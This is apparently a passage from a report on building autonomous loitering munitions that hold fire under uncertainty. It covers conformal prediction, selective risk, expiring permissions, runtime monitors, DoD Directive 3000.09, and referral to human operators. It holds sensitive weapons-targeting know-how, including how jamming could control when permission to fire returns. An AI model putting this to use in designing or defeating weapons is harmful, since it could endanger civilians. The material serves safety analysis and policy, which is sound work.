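| Test | Contacts | Answers | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
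|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 1,000 | 700 | 7 | 70% | 1% |
| New conditions | 1,000 | 650 | 65 | 65% | 10% |

On the new front the software abstains 50 more times, but the answers it does give are wrong ten times as often. A crew that could see only the abstentions might think the safeguard was working, but giving fewer answers doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are safe.

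*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measured this effect by comparing real classifiers with an ideal one that abstains on all its errors before it abstains on any correct answer. The gap between them widened as the shift became more severe, in an artificial problem and in cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but didn't close the gap. Ensembles helped because they changed the classifier's ranking of its answers.

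A classifier can also fail by declining to answer too often. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (August 2026), Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested software for search-and-rescue robots on simulated and real images of a disaster area. One network's expected calibration error seemed to improve from 0.448 in simulation to 0.035 on the real images, where it was right on 98.5% of the pixels that testers scored. But it had labelled only 1.0% of the pixels, down from 6.0% in simulation. A munition that behaved like this would rarely attack a lorry, but it would also miss nearly every launcher. Testers therefore need to measure both coverage and selective risk.

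They also need to allow for chance. Seven errors in 700 answers is an observed rate of 1%, but by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for error-free trials, it supports only the claim that the true rate is below about 1.9%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible classes instead of a single answer, and makes the list longer when the network's record on labelled examples requires it. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it in the 1990s. In the general version that *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes, engineers retrain the model with each candidate label attached to the new object. The split version avoids this. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (2024) sets out the procedure, which for the munition would go as follows:

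1. The engineers collect labelled pictures that the network hasn't trained on, say 99 of them, and choose an acceptable miss rate ε, say 5%.
2. For each picture they compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true class fits. A common choice is 1 minus the network's score for the true class. If the network gave a lorry a "lorry" score of 0.30, the nonconformity score is 0.70.
3. They sort the 99 values from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.95, the 95th value. Suppose it is 0.90.
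4. For each new object, the software lists every class with a nonconformity score of at most 0.90, which means every class that the network scores at 0.10 or more. This list is the prediction set.

The guarantee is that

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new object comes from the same source as the 99 pictures, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with theirs, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

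A cautious weapon could treat an object as a target only if the prediction set contains the target class alone.

| Scores for launcher, lorry, anything else | Prediction set | Treated as a target? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | Launcher, lorry | No |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | Launcher | Yes |
| 0.06, 0.91, 0.03 | Lorry | No |

The software abstains on the long vehicle in the first row because the vehicle's set contains two classes. In the third row, the software answers "not a target". If the network had done better on the 99 pictures and the 95th value had been 0.85, only classes scored at 0.15 or more would have entered the set. The long vehicle's set would then have contained only "launcher", still scored at 0.87.

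A set can also be empty. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual for any of the classes, but whether that holds depends on the nonconformity score. With the nonconformity score used here and a cut-off of 0.40, a class enters the set only if the classifier scores it at 0.60 or more. A vehicle scored at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 would therefore get an empty set because it is ambiguous, while the drilling rig, scored at 0.97, would still get "launcher" alone. Other nonconformity scores add up the class probabilities in order of size, and *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses that the method's usefulness depends heavily on which score is chosen.

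The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration pictures and the new object were equally likely to come in any order. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out that this is the only assumption, and that it is weaker than requiring independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee holds even if the network is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though the sets may then be too large to be useful.

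Battlefield conditions can easily violate exchangeability. The engineers may have calibrated the software in summer and the army may use it in snow, or the enemy may choose which vehicles to put in view. The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With only 99 pictures, the true coverage for the set they collected could easily be 92% or 98%.

### Misses among the single-class sets

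In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the true class, not the share of objects a classifier answers. Coverage of 95% over 1,000 contacts allows 50 misses, which are sets that omit the true class. Suppose 800 of the sets contain two or three classes and 200 contain only one. A set with all three classes can't miss, so misses tend to fall in the smaller sets. The munition attacks only on single-class sets, and if all 50 misses fell among those 200, a quarter of the sets it attacks on would be wrong.

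*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage may be much lower than the stated level among sets a user has picked out. No method can fix this completely. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note that nobody can guarantee exact coverage for each individual object from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. They instead aimed for the right coverage at each level of the classifier's confidence and of a "trust score", which estimates how far the classifier departs from the best possible one. This generally improved coverage within classes and other subgroups on several image datasets. The method also targets the most dangerous cases for a weapon, where the network is confident and wrong.

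The engineers could also calibrate each class separately. They could use only pictures of lorries to find a cut-off at which the set omits "lorry" for at most one lorry in 1,000. Because the munition attacks only when the set contains "launcher" alone, it would attack at most one lorry in 1,000 on average, however rare launchers were. This takes at least 999 pictures of lorries, which must be exchangeable with the lorries on the road. It also does not protect the driver of a drilling rig, because the calibration pictures include no rigs.

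### Controlling errors among accepted cases

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines abstention with conformal prediction. In the first stage, the software accepts only objects above a confidence threshold. In the second, it builds prediction sets for the accepted objects, using only the calibration examples that passed the same threshold. The method limits the average error among accepted objects rather than among all objects.

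Selection can destroy exchangeability. If engineers set the acceptance threshold from the calibration examples alone, they treat those examples differently from the new object. One version of the method, SCRC-T, therefore recalculates the threshold with each new object included, and its guarantee is exact. The other, SCRC-I, fixes the thresholds beforehand, which takes less computing and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. On two public datasets, both versions met their targets and performed almost identically, with SCRC-I slightly more cautious. Munition makers would probably use SCRC-I, since they could fix and test the thresholds before launch.

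Xu and colleagues' formula requires at least 99 accepted calibration examples for a limit of 1%. The guarantee covers all accepted objects together, including those whose sets contain two classes. If the munition attacks only the objects whose set is "launcher" alone, it makes a second selection, and the error rate in that smaller group could be higher. The makers would have to define acceptance so that the accepted objects are exactly those the munition would attack.

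### When conditions change

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee its performance under an arbitrary shift in conditions unless it assumes something about how the shift works or declines to act in some situations. Some methods decline by abstaining on single inputs, and others by rejecting a new set of conditions as a whole. For the munition, rejecting the conditions would mean that the army doesn't launch it on that front at all.

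Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the shift changes how often each kind of picture appears but not how likely a given picture is to show each class. It gives more weight to calibration pictures of the kinds that have become more common. Adaptive conformal inference makes no such assumption. After each answer, it checks whether the set contained the true class and adjusts ε so that the miss rate approaches its target over the long run.

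Argüello Ron and colleagues compared these methods on a second network, which classified patches of ground by terrain type and got 58% of the real patches right. Both the split and the weighted versions put every class into every set. The network gave nearly all its confidence to one class even when it was wrong, so the true class often scored close to zero. A cut-off low enough to include the true class also included all the others. These sets met the guarantee, but a munition using them would never attack.

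Argüello Ron and colleagues did get useful prediction sets from adaptive conformal inference, after a warm-up of 1,000 examples from the real images. But the method requires the true class after each answer, and a munition in flight doesn't receive it. An army might slowly collect the true classes through reconnaissance and by inspecting wreckage, but mostly for vehicles its munitions had attacked.

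*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports how repairing a guarantee after a shift affects how often the software answers. The test used typed requests, some of which fit none of the software's categories. When those requests rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the answers that passed the old threshold were right. Reweighting with the exact new proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the software then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered more requests but was right less often.

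A shift in what the inputs mean was much harder to correct. On a battlefield, this could happen if the enemy began towing dummy launchers that looked just like real ones. The pictures would be the same as before, so reweighting them could not help. In the experiment, at 5% severity, new labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, but coverage fell by about half. At 10% severity, the recalibrated software abstained on everything. Monitoring was also slow, catching a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

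*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) is a method for decisions by language models when conditions change repeatedly and a labelled batch arrives after each change. It is designed to keep selective risk below a limit with high probability, and to update the model only when that improves accuracy in the new conditions without reducing it in the old ones. Because the labels arrive after each change, the old model would still classify the first objects in new conditions.

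| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | True class probabilities and known costs | Lowest expected cost | Miscalibrated scores or wrong costs |
| Threshold tested for selective risk | Enough labelled, independent test answers | Error rate among answers below a limit, with stated confidence | A shift that adds confident errors |
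| Split conformal prediction | Labelled calibration examples | True class in the set at the chosen rate, averaged over all objects | Loss of exchangeability, or acting on only some of the sets |
| Class-by-class conformal prediction | Calibration examples of every class | The chosen rate within each class | A change in how a class looks, or an unknown class |
| Selective conformal risk control | Enough accepted calibration examples | Average error among accepted objects below a limit | Loss of exchangeability, or a further selection |
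| Weighted conformal prediction | Calibration examples and the change in how common each kind of picture is | The chosen rate in the new conditions | Wrong weights, or pictures that now mean something else |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The true class after each answer | The chosen rate over the long run | Missing or late feedback |

### Tests on military targets

Few of these methods have published results on military vehicles. The closest work is *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024), which calibrated radar classifiers with only a small amount of measured data and used the results to build prediction sets with a chosen error rate. It covers both known and unknown types. Unknown types need special treatment because an ordinary prediction set lists only classes from the training data, so it can never contain an unknown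 vehicle's true class.

Other researchers have tested rejection without prediction sets. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, tried to reject look-alike vehicles and background clutter while classifying the standard ten types. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* let a neural network trained on MSTAR label images as unknown. A network can identify many MSTAR vehicles from the ground around them, so the background may have made rejection easier in both studies than it would be in the field. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) uses each object's similarity and dissimilarity to known types to score how identifiable it is, and reports better results than other methods on two datasets.

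The methods for repairing guarantees after a shift in the data were tested on typed requests and patches of terrain. A weapon's makers would have to repeat the tests with launchers, lorries and vehicles absent from the network's training data before relying on such a repair.

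## How a weapon is built to hold fire unless conditions are met

When the munition's classifier abstains, the rest of the software still has to respond to the long vehicle. Under a hold-fire default, the weapon attacks only if every stated condition holds, and it stops if one lapses. A high engagement threshold only compares a score with a number, whereas the default determines what the weapon does when information is missing, out of date or contradictory.

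### Missing, stale and contradictory information

A munition with a hold-fire default would record the time of each score and ignore any score more than, say, half a second old. Otherwise, if the camera froze just after the network had scored the vehicle at 0.97, that score would stay in memory and pass even a threshold of 0.95, although the vehicle may since have driven under some trees and a lorry may have come out.

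When information is missing, whether a weapon fires can depend on how the programmers phrase the condition. For example, a crew may want a munition to attack only inside a ten-kilometre square, but jamming has cut off its satellite navigation, so its position is unknown. If the program holds fire only when the munition is known to be outside the square, the attack goes ahead. If the program attacks only when the munition is known to be inside, it holds fire. The two rules give the same result only when the position is known.

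The same mistake can occur in a single line of code. When a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero, most computers store a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is above or below another number is false. A program that holds fire if the score is below 0.80, and otherwise attacks, would therefore attack when the score is NaN, whereas one that attacks only if the score is at least 0.80 would hold fire.

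Averaging scores can hide disagreement between classifiers. If the camera's classifier gives "launcher" 0.97 and an infrared classifier gives it 0.65, the mean is 0.81, which passes a threshold of 0.80. A design that requires each score to pass separately would hold fire.

None of this helps when both classifiers confidently mistake the folded drilling rig for a launcher, unless another condition for firing depends on information that doesn't come from the classifiers.

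### How engineers build the conditions

A weapon's permission to attack can expire after half a second unless the software rechecks every condition and renews it. Many trains work in a similar way, braking if the driver stops pressing a pedal. If the weapon's checking program crashes, the permission expires and the attack stops. A weapon that needed a command to stop would continue the attack, because the crashed program couldn't send one.

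A weapon can also still have permission to fire after the facts that justified it have changed. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes tying each permission to the evidence it was based on. If the sensor frame, target track, navigation solution or software version changes before the weapon acts, the permission should no longer be valid. A break in the track of the long vehicle, for example, would cancel everything the munition had established about it. This works only if the tracker registers the break. If it switched to a different lorry without registering the change, the permission would carry over to that lorry.

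The same problem arises over longer periods. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. With an expiry time, the brigade would at least have to decide that before launch.

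Designers usually require several conditions to be met at the same time, such as a confident classification, an unbroken track, a position inside the area and time remaining. Each extra condition can also stop a valid attack. If six conditions are each met 95% of the time when the target is a real launcher, and they fail independently, all six are met only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time, so the munition would hold fire on about a quarter of the launchers it should have attacked.

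Limits of area and time don't depend on the classifier at all, but an area limit does depend on navigation. A cautious design lets the permitted area shrink as the position becomes less certain. If the munition's position could be wrong by a distance e, in kilometres, the software permits an attack only when the estimated position is at least e inside every edge of the square:

permitted area = (10 − 2e)² square kilometres, for e up to 5

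With a position error of up to 300 metres, the munition can attack in 88 of its 100 square kilometres. This area falls to 64 square kilometres at an error of one kilometre and to zero at five kilometres, so the munition then holds fire without a separate rule for lost navigation. The target's position needs a similar margin.

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the conditions while the weapon is operating and can block an attack but never order one. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general version, the Simplex architecture, in which a complex component normally controls the system and a much simpler one takes over if the system approaches its limits. Engineers can check the simple component thoroughly even if nobody can fully check the complex one. Many US Air Force F-16s carry a system based on a similar idea that takes over the controls and pulls up when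 the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The hypothetical munition's monitor could check the time, the estimated position, the age of the track and the health of the camera. It could also compare the viewing angle with the angles in the training pictures, as Shaya suggests for radar. But it can't recognize a drilling rig any better than the classifier can. If it relies on the classifier's score to identify the vehicle, it provides no independent check on that identification. A laser rangefinder that measured the vehicle's length would help somewhat, but only by ruling out vehicles of the wrong length.

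### The munition's states

Engineers can write such logic as a list of states, each with its own permitted actions and exits. The timings here are invented.

| State | What the munition may do | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Fly inside the area and look for vehicles | A long vehicle appears: track |
| Track | Follow the vehicle and classify it | All conditions hold for ten seconds: attack permitted. The classifier abstains or checks conflict: look again. The answer is "lorry" or the track breaks: search |
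| Look again | Fly past from a new angle | The new views settle the doubt: track. Doubt remains after two passes: ask |
| Ask | Send pictures to an operator and keep circling | The operator approves and the other conditions hold: attack permitted. The operator refuses, the link fails or a minute passes without an answer: search |
| Attack permitted | Dive, with permission renewed every half second | A condition fails or the software can't check it: abort |
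| Abort | Pull up, or steer for empty ground if too low | Enough height and fuel: search. Otherwise: end the flight at a place the crew chose before launch |

The weapon moves to "abort" from any state if it leaves the area, reaches the time limit or uses up its fuel reserve. In the table, the absence of an event, such as an operator's objection, never triggers an attack.

For the long vehicle, the munition starts in the "track" state. As before, the classifier abstains because its prediction set contains both "launcher" and "lorry". The munition moves to "look again" and starts a second pass, but it loses track of the vehicle among trees and returns to "search". When a vehicle comes out of the trees, the munition treats it as a new object.

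This time the scores are clearer, every condition holds for ten seconds, and the munition dives. Four seconds later, smoke drifts across the road. Once the last valid score is more than half a second old, the permission lapses and the munition pulls up. If the vehicle was a launcher, it may escape.

The crew has to set the weapon's response to lost communications before launch, since it can't send new orders once the link is gone. The weapon can be set to hold fire, but some weapons continue the attack. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, drones could adjust their flight path without a radio signal and pick out targets by onboard vision. But operators had already selected the target groups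 on their screens.

In both cases the weapon was completing an attack on a target a person had chosen. Nobody has chosen the invented munition's target, so it returns to "search" if it loses its link in the "ask" state. Its crew could still let it attack other vehicles that meet every condition without help. That decision would depend on how far they trust the classifier when nobody can correct it.

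### What US policy requires

The main American rule is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that these weapons complete engagements within a time, an area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

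A munition out of contact can't use the second option, so it has to end the engagement. But only a breach of the constraints triggers this requirement, and doubt about what the target is counts only if someone has written it into them. A crew could do that by setting a maximum age for scores or a minimum confidence. The directive also doesn't define "engagement", so it leaves open whether a munition must break off mid-dive.

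In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) compares this text with the 2012 version, whose drafting he led. The 2012 rule limited only time, and the new one also limits area. He concludes that this change prevents the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the wording is looser, because the old text required officials to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and the new one requires "sufficient confidence".

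Senior officials must review whether a design follows the rule before formal development begins, unless the weapon is exempt, as are supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the general policy paragraph that contains the rule, so the rule itself seems to still apply when the review is waived.

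The current directive has no separate rule on lost communications, and "communications degradation" appears in it only as one possible cause of failure. The 2012 version had such a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected.

The practical change may be small for those weapons. A weapon intended to choose new targets whenever its link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would usually need senior review under the current text. For weapons that are already autonomous, neither version prescribes a response to a lost link, and only the general rule about constraints applies.

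The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and have it reviewed annually. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The January 2023 version applies until a revision replaces it.

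The US Department of Defense says in its definition of failure that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A munition that aborted every dive would therefore be unacceptable, even though it would comply with the rule on constraints.

### Testing degraded states and the return of permission

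The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test weapons and other systems that use AI. Testers must combine live tests with simulation to explore failure states safely and to learn how well a system works when degraded. Their plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, and testers must examine whether users can predict its actions when that happens.

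Testers must support monitoring after a system enters service. The manual's examples are automatic alert or disengage systems and the ability to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. Testers must also enable "timely detection of data drift", meaning distribution shift that develops during use.

These are duties to test and monitor. The manual doesn't specify what a munition must do when its camera fails, so a maker could thoroughly document a degraded state in which the weapon still attacks. The manual also leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It covers the invented munition's network, which learned from labelled pictures, but it might not cover a weapon that classifies vehicles with a vision-language model.

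Oktenli finds that these documents call for tests of degraded states, but none of them explicitly calls for measuring the weapon's permission to fire over time. He is most concerned with recovery. Suppose jamming corrupts the munition's data for thirty seconds and permission lapses as it should. If one clean frame then restores full permission, an enemy who controls the interference can influence when the weapon fires.

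The problem also arises without an enemy. If the launcher score runs 0.82, 0.78, 0.83, 0.79, a single threshold of 0.80 gives or removes permission to fire with every reading. Engineers prevent this in thermostats with hysteresis, the use of different levels for switching on and off. Similarly, the munition could lose permission as soon as the score fell below 0.80 and regain it only after ten seconds above 0.90. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately", where recovery depends on lasting evidence, independent confirmation, a new decision by an operator, or some combination.

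He wants testers to plot the weapon's permissions throughout a simulated electronic attack. For the munition, they would record the second jamming began, the second permission lapsed, and how much clean data had accumulated when permission returned. They would then repeat the test with short pulses of interference to see whether the pulses made the weapon switch back and forth. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this fault because the classifier might be right on every clean frame.

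The recovery time would differ between weapons, since a gun defending against a salvo of missiles can't wait ten seconds. Oktenli therefore proposes a common process for setting the rule but doesn't fix one time for all weapons. He reports no trials of the method, so its value in practice is unproven.

One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to create a safe area for its launchers. Oktenli answers that leaving permission in place wouldn't defeat the jamming, and would only allow the weapon to fire despite the uncertainty. He suggests designing the degraded modes to be at least minimally useful. A munition that may not attack could still navigate, keep following the vehicle, relay its position or return.

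That reduces the drawbacks of holding fire but doesn't remove them. Slow recovery can make jamming easier. If permission to fire returns only after ten seconds without interference, an enemy who can disrupt the camera or navigation for one second in every ten would block the munition's attacks indefinitely. The testers would also see this weakness in their plot, and the designers could shorten the delay or add a sensor that the interference doesn't affect.

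### The Harpy, the SPICE-250 and self-deactivating mines

The Harpy, which has been used against radars since the early 1990s, has an unusually direct condition for attack. It homes in on a radar's signal, and its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, says that it aborts if the radar stops emitting. Holding fire carries little risk here, because a radar that has switched off isn't guiding missiles. It would be riskier against a missile launcher, which can be preparing to fire without emitting a signal.

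The radar signal is good evidence of what the target is, but it doesn't show who is nearby. The abort rule protects bystanders only if the radar's crew happens to switch it off in time.

The SPICE-250 is a gliding bomb made by another Israeli company, Rafael, that uses a camera to recognise its target. If it can't attack its primary target, it chooses a secondary one according to a policy set by the user. Air forces could differ on whether it may divert to another vehicle, so anyone assessing the weapon would need to see the settings as well as the design. A bomb without an engine has very little time to look again, so the policy also has to cover where it comes down.

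Self-deactivating mines use the simplest form of expiring permission to fire. The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

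Out of 1,000 such mines, up to 100 could therefore remain after a month, and one could still work after four. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in one case out of a hundred. The backup needs no sensor, radio link or working software, because a fuze that needs power can't go off once its battery is flat. But it limits only how long the mine is active, and an active mine has no way to hold fire on a child. The American directive excludes mines and contains no comparable figures for how reliably an autonomous weapon must shut itself down.

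| Weapon | What keeps permission alive | What ends it | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | The radar's signal | The radar stops emitting | People near the radar |
| SPICE-250 | A match with its target, under the user's settings | Depends on the user's policy | A fixed rule on secondary targets |
| Self-deactivating mine | Battery power | Self-destruction or a flat battery | Who triggers it while it is active |

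### When the fuel runs out

A factory machine can usually be made safe by stopping it, but a munition in the air that finds nothing it may attack still has to come down with its warhead. Some loitering munitions can return and land, although that puts the people recovering them near an armed weapon. Others have to destroy themselves in the air, which scatters debris, or crash with the fuze disarmed, which leaves explosive on the ground.

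Suppose an army launches 100 munitions and 40 find no target that meets every condition. If self-destruction fails one time in twenty, two of those 40 fall with live warheads. A stricter default increases the number that have to come down without striking a target. The Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia hit an apartment building before it reached its apparent target, and a munition steering away from a doubtful target could also hit a building.

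The crew can reduce the risk by choosing empty ground before launch and reserving enough fuel to reach it. They also have to make sure the software never relaxes its conditions as the fuel runs low. Low fuel doesn't make the vehicle any more likely to be a valid target, though someone who thinks of an unused munition as wasted may be tempted to accept a score of 0.70 in the last minute.

### Conditions that share a fault

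Suppose three checks each wrongly pass one lorry in 100. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly pass only one lorry in a million. But if one lorry in 1,000 triggers a fault that makes all three wrongly pass it, the rate rises to about one in 1,000. Making each check's independent errors ten times rarer would hardly lower that rate.

The invented munition uses one camera for classification, tracking and the second look, so a smear on the lens could affect all three. If satellite navigation supplies both the position and the time, one false signal could defeat both the area limit and the time limit. A simple clock that starts at launch would keep the time limit independent.

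Duplicate equipment doesn't solve this if both copies have the same flaw. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its main and backup navigation units, which ran the same software, met the same error and shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. A monitor that used a second copy of the munition's network would be just as vulnerable. Testers can look for shared faults by disabling or falsifying one sensor at a time and counting how many conditions still appear to hold.

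### Settings that users loosen

Troops under rocket fire who watch a munition abort three dives have a strong reason to relax its conditions for attacking, and often they may only need to change a setting. Some weapons that can operate autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack.

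The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which mode a weapon was in. Its manufacturer, STM, says an operator is meant to carry out every part of a precision strike. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but STM disputes this.

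American commanders who modify an autonomous weapon in a way that requires senior review may not use it without approval. The Department of Defense also requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those it approved. The engagement threshold isn't on that list, so it is a matter of judgement whether lowering it from 0.95 to 0.80 counts as a substantial change to the algorithm. In the earlier example of 900 lorries, that change raised false engagements from two to five.

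Makers can lock the outer limits and let crews make settings only stricter. They can also have the munition transmit its settings before launch, so that a record survives the explosion. But if the locked factory settings turn out to be too strict, troops would have to wait for new software while launchers fired on them. The directive partly addresses this by requiring officials to verify, before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

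## Handing doubtful targets to a human operator

When the munition can't confidently classify the long vehicle, it can send pictures to an operator and keep circling. In this approach, which engineers call referral, the machine acts on clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a person.

Suppose the software classifies 1,000 long vehicles. It assigns high confidence to 900 of them and misclassifies 18 of those. It refers the other 100 to a human operator, and would have misclassified 30 of them without that referral.

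| Who decides the 100 doubtful cases | Errors in confident cases | Errors in doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| An operator who usually adopts the software's top class | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| An operator who judges independently | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| An operator who is never wrong | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Even a perfect operator leaves 18 errors uncorrected, because the software never refers the mistakes it makes with high confidence, such as misclassifying the drilling rig. If snow raised the number of these confident mistakes to 60, the operator might see no more referrals than before.

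An army could partly make up for this by also referring a random sample of confident cases to operators. Checking 45 of the 900 would catch only about one of the 18 errors. But if the errors rose to 60, operators would find about three in every 45, and over several weeks they would probably notice the increase.

### What the operator needs

Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that in many situations the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation.

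The time an operator has to judge each vehicle depends on how many are referred to them. If 40 munitions each refer one vehicle every ten minutes to the same operator, that operator has an average of 15 seconds per vehicle. Making the munitions more cautious sends more vehicles to the operator and leaves less time for each.

The operator also needs information that the machine lacks. A person looking at the same blurred picture may do no better than the network, but one who can check where the vehicle came from, or ask troops nearby, might resolve the doubt. In 2026, American personnel prepared to board a Chinese ship after an intelligence report warned that it was carrying nuclear material to Iran. An analyst then checked the underlying work and found that a chatbot had misclassified the cargo, according to Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026),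 a conservative outlet's summary of a CNN report with anonymous sources.

Reviewers with poor information can approve a terrible mistake. An American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed more than 150 people. Citing former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. People would have reviewed the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but their outdated information gave them little reason to doubt it.

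Finally, the operator has to form their own view of the target. If an operator sees "launcher, 0.87" and agrees because of the number, the agreement adds no evidence that the target is a launcher.

### Setting the amount of checking by the score

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a controller that sets how much human checking each detection gets. All three were at the US Army War College, and West Point hosts the paper.

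The controller has two inputs, each from 0 to 100: the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance of risk, which the commander sets with a dial. It sorts each input into low, moderate or high. Nine rules written by the programmers, one for each combination, then set the level of human involvement from 0 (minimum) to 1 (maximum). For example, low confidence with low tolerance gives the maximum, and high confidence with high tolerance gives the minimum.

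| Classifier's confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, so a small change in the score doesn't cause a sudden jump in the result. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high, and a tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate. Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the values in the table, the result is

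0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5

A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement.

At the maximum level of human involvement, people verify the software's output at every step. At the minimum level, the software handles everything except the final authorisation. The moderate level works like the minimum one, except that a person must step in if the classifier's confidence or the assessment of collateral risk does not meet a strict threshold. A person always authorises the attack, so the proposal describes a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

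The design treats the softmax score as the probability that the classification is right. If the network scores the drilling rig at 0.97, its confidence counts as high, so under the rules above even a commander with low risk tolerance gets only moderate involvement. A score of 0.97 would probably pass the strict threshold too. The final officer would then be the first person required to inspect the classification, and would receive it along with a recommended weapon and a risk estimate. Lowering the risk tolerance would therefore do little to stop the most confident errors. An underconfident network would instead fill the analysts' queue with targets it had classified correctly.

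Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge the risk from distribution shift but report no experiment with the controller. Its design allows for more inputs, and a useful one would be whether testers had tried the network in the current conditions. If they hadn't, the controller could treat the network's confidence as low, whatever the score.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

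Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised on five. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more, with some features partly or fully hidden. After most answers, they received advice and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

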